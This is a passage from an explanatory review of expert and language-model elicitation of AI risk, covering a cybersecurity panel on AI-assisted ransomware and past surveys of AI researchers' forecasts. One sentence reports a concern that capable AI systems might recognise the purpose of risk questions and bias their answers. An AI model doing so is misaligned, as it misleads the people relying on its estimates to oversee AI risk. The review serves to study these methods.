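Both of the team's papers justify the four-step question on the grounds that it reduces overconfidence, but neither tests this. The panel could not have tested it, since nobody knows the true values. Lorenz and Fritz partially checked it by asking language models for plausible ranges for quantities with known answers. The ranges contained the truth in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Asking for "plausible" values evidently does not guarantee wide enough ranges, at least from language models.

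### Nine experts with 50 estimates each

The organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine may have been unusually interested in or worried about AI, and readers can't tell from their estimates what the other 34 would have said.

The workload probably deterred some experts. In each round, every expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI, with four numbers per estimate, for a total of 200 numbers along with written reasons. Murray and colleagues say that one model can take up to a month of part-time work. To save effort, they did not ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

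Some of the answers suggest that the experts found the task difficult. According to Lorenz and Fritz, the experts left blank 13% of the spaces provided for their reasons. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI on one factor.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities was greater for more capable AI systems. This may reflect real uncertainty about systems that nobody had yet seen, but part of the difference could arise because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a number of groups has no such limit.

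Multiplying the factors magnifies disagreement between experts. If one expert's figure is 1.5 times another's on each of the four factors, their estimates of total damage differ by a factor of about five. In the panel's results, the mean increase in damage was above the 75th percentile of the simulation runs. A minority of very high outcomes pulled the mean up, so a reader who saw only the mean would get a poor idea of what most of the panel's answers implied.

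Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as might be sensible for someone who knows the others disagree. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. A low correlation isn't necessarily a fault, because an expert who knows something the others don't should be both far from the average and confident.

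### Few people know both subjects

To answer the panel's questions, an expert has to infer what criminals could do with an AI system from a test task that the system can solve. A specialist in cyber crime knows how criminal groups work and what stops their attacks, but may not know what else a system that solves the task can probably do. An AI researcher may be able to judge that but know too little about the criminals.

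Murray and colleagues acknowledge that few people know both AI and cybersecurity, and suggest that the shortage may be worse for biological weapons, because biology and AI have less in common. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report the same concern from a workshop of 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants thought meaningful estimates required both kinds of knowledge. The shortage may ease as practical knowledge of AI spreads.

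The organisers of the nine-person panel gave the experts background evidence, advice on forecasting and short calibration exercises, and had superforecasters question their reasoning. These steps can help experts express what they know as probabilities, but are less likely to fill gaps in their knowledge of AI. Superforecasters could make the estimates themselves, but Jackson and colleagues leave open whether superforecasters could judge how much an AI ability helps with a particular step of an attack. Organisers could also split the question so that experts in each field answer the part they know about. The same option arises when economists and AI specialists forecast the economy.

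In a small experiment, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert a model with 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. They warned him that some values might be false, and he objected to all three. However, where they had raised a figure from 50% to 85%, he called the estimates "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. He evidently knew enough to move the numbers in the right direction, but a reviewer who had not been warned might not have made such a mild objection.

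### Language models as simulated experts

Because experts were scarce and expensive, the team also tried language models. They wrote descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each of them. The instructions asked the model to analyze the benchmark task, give a plausible range, check for overconfidence and then make a final estimate. The team used only one round because a second round did not improve the estimates.

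On the ransomware model, the team could compare the simulated experts with the nine people. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. They also sometimes estimated a smaller effect for a more capable AI system, which makes no sense, because the more capable system could by assumption do everything the weaker one could.

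For two of the nine models, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI systems of late 2025 reduced the damage from attacks. Their written reasons mentioned that unreliable AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers. But part of the reduction came from how the team turned ranges into averages. For quantities, the mean of the fitted curve is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

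where the lowest and highest values are the ends of the curve. Suppose the baseline has a best guess of 10 and runs from 1 to 100. Its mean is 23.5. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 10 but gives a narrow curve from 8 to 12, the mean is 10. The estimated damage falls by more than half, even though the best guess has not changed. Overconfidence can therefore look like a finding that AI makes attacks less harmful.

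Lorenz and Fritz tested a fuller version of the idea in *Scalable Delphi*. A language model plays each of five experts, and another model, acting as mediator, summarises their first answers anonymously before they revise them. On three cybersecurity benchmarks, the panel estimated an AI agent's hidden success rate from other agents' results. For the two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98.

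The models' predictions clearly depended on information about the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on two of the benchmarks fell below zero. The predictions were also not just memorized scores. On the one benchmark old enough to have been in the models' training data, their errors were about three to four times larger when they had to recall the scores without the other agents' results.

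The high correlations are weaker support for simulated panels than they seem. On BountyBench, part of the correlation came from predicting that AI agents are better at fixing flaws than at finding them. Within a single type of task, the average correlation was only 0.71. The tests also used a single round without the mediator, so they did not measure whether discussion improves the estimates. Predicting one agent's test score from the scores of similar agents is also much easier than predicting what criminals will do with AI.

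Feedback between rounds can make the answers worse. Lorenz and Fritz gave simulated experts the same task as the nine-person panel, including a question about the average ransom among firms that pay. The briefing gave a baseline of $550,000 and a payment rate of 30%. With each language model, four of the five simulated experts mistakenly multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, while the human experts started from $550,000. The one Claude Opus 4.1 expert that had read the question as intended first answered $575,000, then cut its estimate to $275,000 after seeing the others' much lower answers. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning, and clearer wording removed it.

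The imaginary backgrounds also added little lasting variety to the estimates. When the same language model played different experts, the estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points on average before feedback and 0.5 after. When different models played the same expert, the estimates differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. A panel that uses only one model can therefore appear to have reached a consensus when a different model would have given another answer.

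### Does agreement with people show accuracy?

Human panels are themselves an uncertain standard. In an earlier exercise by members of the SaferAI team, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated how likely attackers using AI were to succeed at one task. The panels' answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the exercise, GPT-5.1 differed from the panel with the higher estimates by only 5 points. It was closer to that panel than the other human panel was, so it also disagreed substantially with the other panel.

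The choice of language model matters even more for quantities. These are the final medians for the most capable AI system in the ransomware study, with a last row that multiplies the two medians as a rough guide to the number of attacks:

| | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
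| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Claude Opus 4.1's figures imply about 19 times as many attempts as GPT-5.1's. Both models mentioned the same limits on criminal groups, such as law enforcement, so their written reasons don't explain the gap. GPT-5.1's figures were much closer to those of the human experts, but nobody knows whether the experts were right.

The agreement between the people and the language models is weaker evidence because they didn't reach their answers independently. Both received the same baseline figures, and anchoring on those figures could bring their answers together whether or not the figures were any good. Language models also learn from the kind of published reports that experts read. Murray and colleagues accept that two methods can agree and both be wrong. The research teams overlap as well, since Mario Fritz co-wrote both *Scalable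 Delphi* and the study of the nine-person panel.

Disagreement is more informative, because at least one of the answers must be wrong. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated an expert study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 under high warming, both language models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts. The original study was published before the models were trained, so its results might have been in their training data, but their estimates were still only about half the experts'.

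At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, some participants doubted simulated experts because the approach is new and has little supporting evidence. There was also strong interest in testing whether it works, since human experts are scarce and elicitation is expensive. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI systems to estimate the risks of AI is circular, and that more capable systems might recognise the purpose of the questions and bias their answers. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more, even if a simulated one forecasts better.

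For now, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, but they argue that publishing them is still useful because other experts can see where they disagree. This seems right for the human panel, whose separate estimates and reasons show which factors cause the disagreement. The argument is less convincing for the eight models with only simulated experts, where some of the disagreement may come from the choice of language model.

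A proper test would compare the estimates with events. Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions before controlled trials in which some people attempt cyber tasks with AI and others without it. Security companies could also check one ransomware model's prediction that each group will make many more attacks once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks. But AI systems and criminals' methods are both changing quickly, so a rise in attacks would be hard to attribute to a particular level of AI. Controlled trials avoid that problem, but they can only test systems that already exist.

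## The 2012–2013 poll on human-level AI and the people who did not answer

The earliest known poll of experts on human-level AI dates from 1972. The respondents were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, and the AI researcher Donald Michie published the results in 1973. One question was how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, reports that 27% of respondents expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later still. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median at 50 years, or 2022. This figure is rough because there seem to have been only five options, so someone who expected 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

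Little else is known about the poll. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran it, and Michie did not report how many people the organisers had approached. The last option was apparently "more than 50 years", so anyone who thought human-level AI would never happen had to choose that or skip the question. Another question was about the risk of machines taking over human affairs. About half of those who replied called the risk "negligible" and most of the rest called it "substantial", but Michie did not say how many people replied.

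Participants at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College in July 2006, voted on the earliest that machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 who voted, 41% chose "more than 50 years", another 41% chose "never", and 19% expected it within 50 years. Leaving out everyone who answered "never" raises that last share to 32%.

The AI@50 poll does not show that 41% of AI experts thought human-level AI impossible. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* repeats Muehlhauser's cautions that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have taken the question to include consciousness. On the same day, only 14% answered "never" when asked how soon people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

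### Four groups and 170 answers

The organisers of AI@50 did not publish these votes. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, printed them alongside the results of a larger poll of their own. The two philosophers had sent a short online questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013:

| Group | Members | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
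| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| AGI | Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is not limited to particular tasks | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% |
| TOP100 | The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% |
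| All | | 549 | 170 | 31% |

A few people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom asked them only once but counted their answers in each group, so the 170 answers may come from slightly fewer than 170 people.

Müller and Bostrom asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption, and gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist. For each probability, they could choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

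These are the median years, with the means in brackets:

| Group | 10% probability | 50% probability | 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 (2043) | 2048 (2092) | 2080 (2247) |
| AGI | 2022 (2033) | 2040 (2073) | 2065 (2130) |
| EETN | 2020 (2033) | 2050 (2097) | 2093 (2292) |
| TOP100 | 2024 (2034) | 2050 (2072) | 2070 (2168) |
| All | 2022 (2036) | 2040 (2081) | 2075 (2183) |

A few very distant years raise all the means, as they did in the survey that Adamczewski analysed. In a group of 29, one person who answers 5000 instead of 2100 raises the mean by 100 years.

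### How recruitment shaped the totals

Three of the four groups had a median of 2048 or 2050 for the 50% question, but the combined median was 2040, the same as the AGI group's. That group was 20% of the people invited but gave 42% of the answers, while the Greek association was 46% of those invited and gave 15%.

The groups that responded most were the ones that knew the poll's organisers. Müller had organised the PT-AI conference, and he and Bostrom had organised one of the AGI conferences and hosted the other. They assumed that most people in the other two groups had never heard of them, and thought this helped explain the response rates.

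Recruitment had a larger effect on the estimates of risk. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These are the mean probabilities for the two bad ones:

| Group | Bad on balance | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 13% | 18% |

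The two groups recruited from conferences on AI theory (PT-AI) and general AI (AGI) rated an existential catastrophe two to four times as probable as the other two groups did. Earlier expected dates for HLMI cannot explain the whole gap, because the PT-AI group's median date was close to those of the Greek researchers and the most cited authors. Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but they also say that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work.

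People may go to such conferences because they already take the risks seriously, or they may have thought about the risks more than their colleagues and have better-founded views. The poll cannot distinguish these explanations. Either way, the combined figure depends on the mix of groups. Weighting each group by the number of people invited instead of the number who answered would lower the mean probability of an existential catastrophe from 18% to about 12%. Neither weighting is correct, because the four groups together are not a sample of any definite population of experts.

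### Counting the answer "never"

For the 90% question, 28 of the 170 respondents (16.5%) ticked "never". Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the medians and means. They had to do this for the means, since no year can stand for "never". But they could have kept the answers in the medians, because a median depends only on the order of the answers, and "never" comes after every year.

Suppose that the other 142 respondents all named a year. With the 28 "never" answers at the end of the line, the middle of the 170 answers comes just after the 85th. The 85th answer is 60% of the way through the 142 that named a year. The median therefore moves from the 50th percentile of those answers to about the 60th. In general, if a share *n* of respondents answers "never", the median lies at this point among the remaining answers:

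0.5 / (1 − *n*)

The published median of 2075 for a 90% probability is therefore too early as a summary of all the respondents. Müller and Bostrom do not report the 60th percentile, but anyone could calculate it from the raw answers they put online. Counting the "never" answers hardly affects the other two questions. Seven people ticked "never" for the 50% question, which moves the median to the 52nd percentile of the years given, and two ticked it for the 10% question.

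A person who thinks there is even a 15% chance that HLMI is impossible has to answer "never" to the 90% question. Of the 28 people who gave that answer, at least 21 did not tick "never" for the 50% question, so they presumably thought HLMI more likely than not to arrive eventually. Treating all 28 as people who rejected the whole idea would therefore be a mistake, as would leaving them out.

Some of the people who named years may also have been doubters. The first question asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and about 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim". Taken literally, that answer rules HLMI out, yet only two people ticked "never" for a 10% probability. Some of the others may have misread the option, and some may have given years for something they did not expect to happen.

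### What can be concluded when most people do not answer

The "never" answers are at least on record. Another 379 invitations produced no answer at all. Economists have a way to work out what a survey can establish without any assumption about the people who are missing, which they call partial identification. It starts by splitting the population in two. If *r* is the response rate, then for any year:

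share of everyone who would name that year or an earlier one = *r* × (share among respondents) + (1 − *r*) × (share among non-respondents)

The survey provides the response rate, *r*, and the share of respondents who gave a particular answer. The share among non-respondents could be anything from 0 to 1. The share for the whole population therefore lies between *r* times the respondents' share and that product plus 1 − *r*. The width of this range equals the probability that an answer is missing (*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, 2026).

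Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, applied this to an American survey of young adults. Of the 6,812 people in the sample, 5,556 reported whether they had a job in 1991, and 78% of those did. If none of the missing people had jobs, the true rate was 64%, and if all of them did, it was 82%. The range was 18 points wide even though the response rate was also 82%. Sampling error was much smaller, at about one point either way for each end of the range, so a larger survey with the same response rate would have been barely more informative.

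The same reasoning gives limits for a median. In the AGI group, 72 of 111 people answered and 39 did not. If all 111 had answered, the median would have been the 56th answer in order of date. Suppose first that all 39 missing people would have named earlier years than anyone who answered. The 56th answer overall is then the 17th of the 72 actual answers, since 39 + 17 = 56. If instead all 39 would have named later years, or "never", the median is the 56th of the 72. As a formula, the true median lies between these two points in the distribution of actual answers:

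(*r* − 0.5) / *r* and 0.5 / *r*

Because 65% of the AGI group answered, we can only say that the median for the whole group lies between the 23rd and 77th percentiles of the answers received, roughly the middle half. A 90% response rate would have narrowed the range to between the 44th and 56th percentiles. *Partial Identification* gives a version of these bounds that works for any quantile, which the economist Charles Manski published in 1994.

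When fewer than half of the people invited answer, their answers put no limits on the median for the whole group. For the whole poll, with 31% answering, the first formula gives a negative number and the second a number above 1. The 379 missing answers outnumber the 170 actual ones, so the median would fall among the missing answers whether they were all early or all late. From the data alone, the median for everyone invited could be any year, or "never". In the PT-AI group, 43 of 88 people answered, just under half, so its median has no limits either.

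A share or a probability must lie between 0% and 100%, so the poll's other results do have limits, but very wide ones. About half of the respondents gave 2040 or an earlier year for the 50% question. Among everyone invited, that share could be anywhere from about 15% to 85%. The mean probability of an existential catastrophe was 18% among respondents, but could be anywhere from 6% to 75% among everyone invited.

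The usual margin of error for the first of these results would be much smaller, because it ignores missing answers. For 170 answers from a random sample, it is about 7.5 points either way, compared with 35 points for the missing answers. Election polls also report only the margin of sampling error. Dominitz and Manski (2024) object to this in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* and propose a total margin that also covers non-response.

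The published medians therefore depend on the assumption that people who did not answer would have given similar answers to those who did. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) calls this kind of assumption implausible for people who decline a voluntary survey, although survey designers routinely make it when they weight their results. No one can test the assumption with the survey's own data, which contain nothing about the people who did not answer.

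According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician Cochran tried these worst-case ranges for surveys in 1953 and gave them up because they were too cautious to be useful. It is hard to believe that all 379 missing answers would have fallen on the same side of the median of the 170 received. A reader who wants a narrower range can make an assumption about the missing answers. For example, if between 30% and 70% of the non-respondents would have given 2040 or earlier, then between 36% and 64% of everyone invited would have done so. Giving a range with its assumption is more honest than giving a single figure, because others can see the assumption and disagree with it.

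Some people fail to answer for reasons that have little to do with their opinions. Müller and Bostrom did not have the Greek researchers' addresses and had to write to a mailing list, which many members may not read. Famous professors ignore many questionnaires. Missing answers of this kind might not distort the results much. But some people refuse because they reject the idea behind the questions, and leaving them out would skew the results towards early dates.

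### The attempt to reach the non-respondents

In their letter to the most cited authors, Müller and Bostrom warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody took part. They asked people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided".

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s and gave a keynote at the 2011 conference, still refused. He replied that even formulating such a questionnaire "is biased and is a waste of time". (A later survey avoided some refusals of this kind by asking for views instead of probabilities.)

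Müller and Bostrom wanted to find out whether the other non-respondents thought like Dreyfus, so they picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the PT-AI group and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did, one from PT-AI and two from the most cited group. On the 50% question, the PT-AI respondent gave a year 55 years later than that group's median, while the other two gave years that were on average 25 years earlier than their group's median.

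Müller and Bostrom say that the sample is too small for a confident judgement, but that they found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later. They note that all three non-respondents in the sample expected it earlier than the mean for their group. This is a weak test, because a few very late answers had raised the means, and most of the original respondents also gave dates earlier than the mean. Compared with the medians, one of the three gave a later date and two gave earlier ones, which is about what chance would produce if non-respondents were no different from respondents.

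Even if all three had agreed, the check could not have shown much, because 25 of the 28 people still did not answer. The three who answered after a personal request are probably more like the original respondents than the other 25 are, and someone with Dreyfus's views would most likely be among the 25. If all 28 had answered, the check could have estimated the share of non-respondents in those two groups who expected HLMI by a given year to within about 20 percentage points. With only three answers, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

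### Wording chosen to avoid resistance

Müller and Bostrom also tried to word the questionnaire so that fewer people would refuse to answer. They thought that the phrase "human-level intelligence" would put some people off, and that terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" would associate the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions. So they coined a new term and defined it by what a machine can do, without specifying how it works or whether it thinks. They kept the form to four questions about AI and three about the respondent.

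This may have brought in people who would otherwise have refused, but it made the question less precise. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have defined "most" and specified whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. One expert wrote that they could not tell what a "typical human" is, but Müller and Bostrom persuaded them to answer anyway.

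Other respondents raised further difficulties in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. One asked whether a system built for a single profession would count. If so, the respondent thought, HLMI might already exist, depending on how finely one divides professions, since "scientist" could be one profession or hundreds. Another wondered whether the definition required robots, since software might do an accountant's work but cannot play professional tennis. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer pointed out that new professions keep appearing, so the list of professions will have changed by the time HLMI arrives, if it ever does.

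Mark Bishop, who suspected that the sample was too optimistic, took the definition to require one machine that could do most professions at the same time. He thought machines might match people in some narrow professions but would never do this, so he said he had to answer "never". Part of his disagreement with the respondent who thought the target might already have been reached was about what the definition meant. Tom Ziemke objected that most of the questionnaire made sense only to people who believed HLMI was possible, and that asking the others to assume it would make the answers hard to interpret. This particularly affects the risk figures, which include answers from people who were imagining HLMI but did not expect it.

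The vague definition may therefore have reduced the number of missing answers but made the answers harder to compare with each other. It also makes them hard to compare with later polls. Surveys of AI authors such as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) use the same term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, a much higher standard than doing most professions as well as a typical person.

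## Four surveys of AI researchers and the effect of question wording

Müller and Bostrom's results depended heavily on which groups they had invited. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, and her colleagues instead invited researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They have run their Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of the 2023 questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so readers can compare the years. The organisers also give different versions of some questions to randomly chosen respondents, and a change of wording can shift the forecasts more than a year of dramatic progress in AI does.

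### Recruiting from author lists

In 2016 and 2022 the organisers recruited from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, and emailed every author from the previous year whose address they could find. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 18,459 of the addresses worked and 2,778 people responded, a rate of 15%.

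The organisers first tried the 2023 survey on two pilot groups of about 1,000 people each, offering one group $50 per person and the other nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered everyone $50. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, so that people's opinions about risk would have less influence on whether they took part.

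In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that a 15% response rate is normal or even high for a survey of this size, and mentions a similar survey of AI researchers with a rate of 4%. But a normal response rate can still leave much uncertainty about the views of everyone invited. For example, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. By the worst-case reasoning applied to the 2012–2013 poll, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. The answers put no limits on any median for the whole group, because fewer than half of those invited replied.

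A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had been less likely to open the survey. The organisers have some evidence against a large bias. They looked up many of the non-respondents and found that most groups had taken part at similar rates. Women were about two thirds as likely to respond as the average person, but made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who took their first degree in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond. The respondents from this group expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than other respondents and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their lower response rate made the survey's overall dates for human-level AI slightly later and its probabilities of extinction slightly lower.

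These checks concern people's backgrounds, but researchers with the same background can still disagree about AI. In 2024 the organisers included a link for people to say why they were declining. Only 12 of the tens of thousands invited used it, too few to represent everyone who declined. Two of the 12 gave reasons connected with their opinions, such as not wanting to help the case for slowing AI down. The vague invitation is a better safeguard against people declining because of their opinions, since most had to decide whether to take part before they knew the questions.

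### Asking for dates or for probabilities

The survey's main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which here means that unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should consider only whether this is feasible, not whether anyone would use the machines.

Half of the respondents, chosen at random, gave the number of years until they thought HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Most other questions used 50 years as the last period. The organisers had put 40 in the 2016 survey by mistake and kept it so that the results would stay comparable.)

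Adamczewski gives the median answers from 2023:

| Version | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years | 50% in 20 years | 90% in 50 years |
| Fixed years | 10% within 10 years | 30% within 20 years | 50% within 40 years |

People who gave dates typically thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while those who gave probabilities typically put the chance at 30% within 20 years and 50% only within 40. The organisers had split the respondents at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs, and the difference must come almost entirely from the questions.

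The gap remains after the organisers combine each half's answers into a single forecast. The probability of HLMI reaches 50% after 17 years when respondents were given fixed probabilities, and after 34 years when they were given fixed years. Fixed years also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022, and in 2023 for particular jobs. Among people asked for the probability that machines could do a shop assistant's work by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among those asked instead when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or an earlier year.

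Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the organisers give them equal weight. Neither seems neutral, because asking when something will be 90% likely implies that it will become likely at some point, while someone asked for probabilities for three fixed years can easily give low numbers for all of them.

Question wording distorts comparisons between years less than it distorts the forecast dates. In 2022 the combined forecast for HLMI was 37 years away. In 2023 even the later of the forecasts from the two question versions was only 34 years away, so a different mix of questions cannot explain why the expected date moved closer. A survey with stable wording can therefore show that opinions have shifted even when the dates are unreliable.

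### Every task or every occupation

Asking about jobs has a larger effect. Some respondents, again chosen at random, gave forecasts for the full automation of labour, which the survey defines as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. As with HLMI, the survey asked them to consider only feasibility.

These are the combined forecasts, as *Thousands of AI Authors* reports them:

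| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 10% chance | Full automation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The forecasts put the 50% date for full automation 77, 104 and 69 years after the 50% date for HLMI. The two dates should be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, decides whether to operate, cuts, stitches and explains the risks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these and coordinate them. So full automation should apparently come no later than HLMI.

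OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier. In the 2023 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks made a difference more than five times as large.

The organisers do not know the reason, but they mention several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Perhaps the people who answered about occupations allowed for a war or some other disaster. The raw answers make it possible to work out how likely they would have had to think this. On average, people gave HLMI an 18.3% chance within ten years and full automation a 6.0% chance. Suppose that everyone saw the same probability *d* of a disruption within ten years, and that a disruption would rule out full automation in that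 period. The average for full automation should then be at least

(1 − *d*) × 18.3%

which falls to 6.0% only if *d* is about 67%. It is hard to believe that AI researchers in 2023 thought science was twice as likely as not to suffer a major disruption by 2033. The missing assumption may explain part of the gap but can't plausibly explain most of it.

Another possible explanation is that people think of physical work when they read about occupations and of mental work when they read about tasks. This is probably not the full explanation, because respondents expected machines to be able to do the electrical wiring in a new home, without human help, in about 17 years, or by about 2040. Wiring is only one kind of physical work, but given that forecast, a general doubt about robots is unlikely to explain why respondents expected full automation only in 2116.

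The earlier questions may matter more. Before the question about full automation, people forecast when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and health care. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. People who answered the HLMI question had no such prompt and may not have thought about the hardest task.

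If this is the main cause, the later dates reflect more thought about the difficult cases, but they could still be wrong. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction and forecast when firms would replace their workers. The organisers tested their questions by having people talk aloud as they answered, but could not prevent such misreadings or determine how common they were. They could learn more by asking some people the full automation question without the earlier ones, and adding the assumption about science to the question for others.

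Most readers hear only about the earlier date, the one for HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors* reports forecasts for both HLMI and full automation. Adamczewski looked at 20 publications that cited it and found seven that gave at least one of these forecasts, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The problem began with the organisers' summaries. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* led with the HLMI date and admitted in the same sentence that leaving out the other question biased the result.

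### How three answers become one forecast

A date such as 2047 is not an answer that any respondent had to give. The organisers produce it in three steps:

1. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, which gives that person's probability for every year.
2. For each year, they take the mean of all these probabilities. The results form a single combined curve.
3. They find the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%.

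In the first step they use gamma curves, which generally cannot pass through all three points. They choose the curve that makes the sum of the squared gaps as small as possible:

Σ (*p* − *q*)²

where *p* is the probability the person gave and *q* is the curve's probability at the same date. Adamczewski objects that this formula treats a gap of five percentage points as equally serious everywhere. Between 50% and 55% it is a small change of mind, but between 94% and 99% it turns a real doubt into near certainty. When a gamma curve cannot fit all three answers, the formula therefore tends to fit two of them well and neglect the 10% or 90% answer. This is how one respondent's 90% became 99.98%. The squared gap was only about 0.01, so the formula barely registered the error.

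Adamczewski prefers a formula known as log loss:

−Σ [*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)]

For a stated probability of 90%, log loss is 0.33 if the curve also gives 90% and 0.85 if the curve gives 99.98%, so it penalises false certainty heavily. Yet switching to log loss changed the combined forecast as little as using flexible curves did, because the bad fits had little effect on the average of hundreds of curves.

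The organisers also cleaned up the answers. Some people typed a calendar year, such as 2033, where the form required a number of years, so the organisers subtracted 2023. They deleted answers in which an event became less likely to have happened as time went on, a mistake that 196 people made at least once. They replaced "never" or "infinity" with 100 million years, which keeps the person's probability near zero for every year that matters and includes their opinion in the combined curve. Müller and Bostrom had left such answers out.

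However, the replacement drastically changes any average of dates. About 390 people gave dates for full automation, and two entries of 100 million years would be enough to produce a mean of roughly 500,000 years, like the one Adamczewski found for the 10% question.

### What changes in the reanalysis

The second step matters much more than the first. Suppose that half the respondents give an event a 95% chance by some year and the other half give it 5%. The mean is 50%, which suggests that the respondents are unsure, although none of them are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the survey's 2047 date a median estimate, but it is the year when the mean of the respondents' probabilities reaches 50%.

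Adamczewski found a similar split in the real answers about full automation. For 2080 and 2100, the respondents' curves form two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. A combined forecast close to 50% for those years reflects disagreement between two fairly confident groups. The answers about HLMI also vary widely but don't divide so sharply.

Plotting the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year gives a steeper curve than plotting the mean. In the near future the median is lower than the mean, because most people give low probabilities but a few give high ones that raise the mean. Later the median is higher, because most people become nearly certain but some remain doubtful and lower the mean. The median therefore makes the group look surer of the timing.

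Adamczewski also put the answers about tasks and occupations together, with equal weight. The preferred version uses flexible curves and the median:

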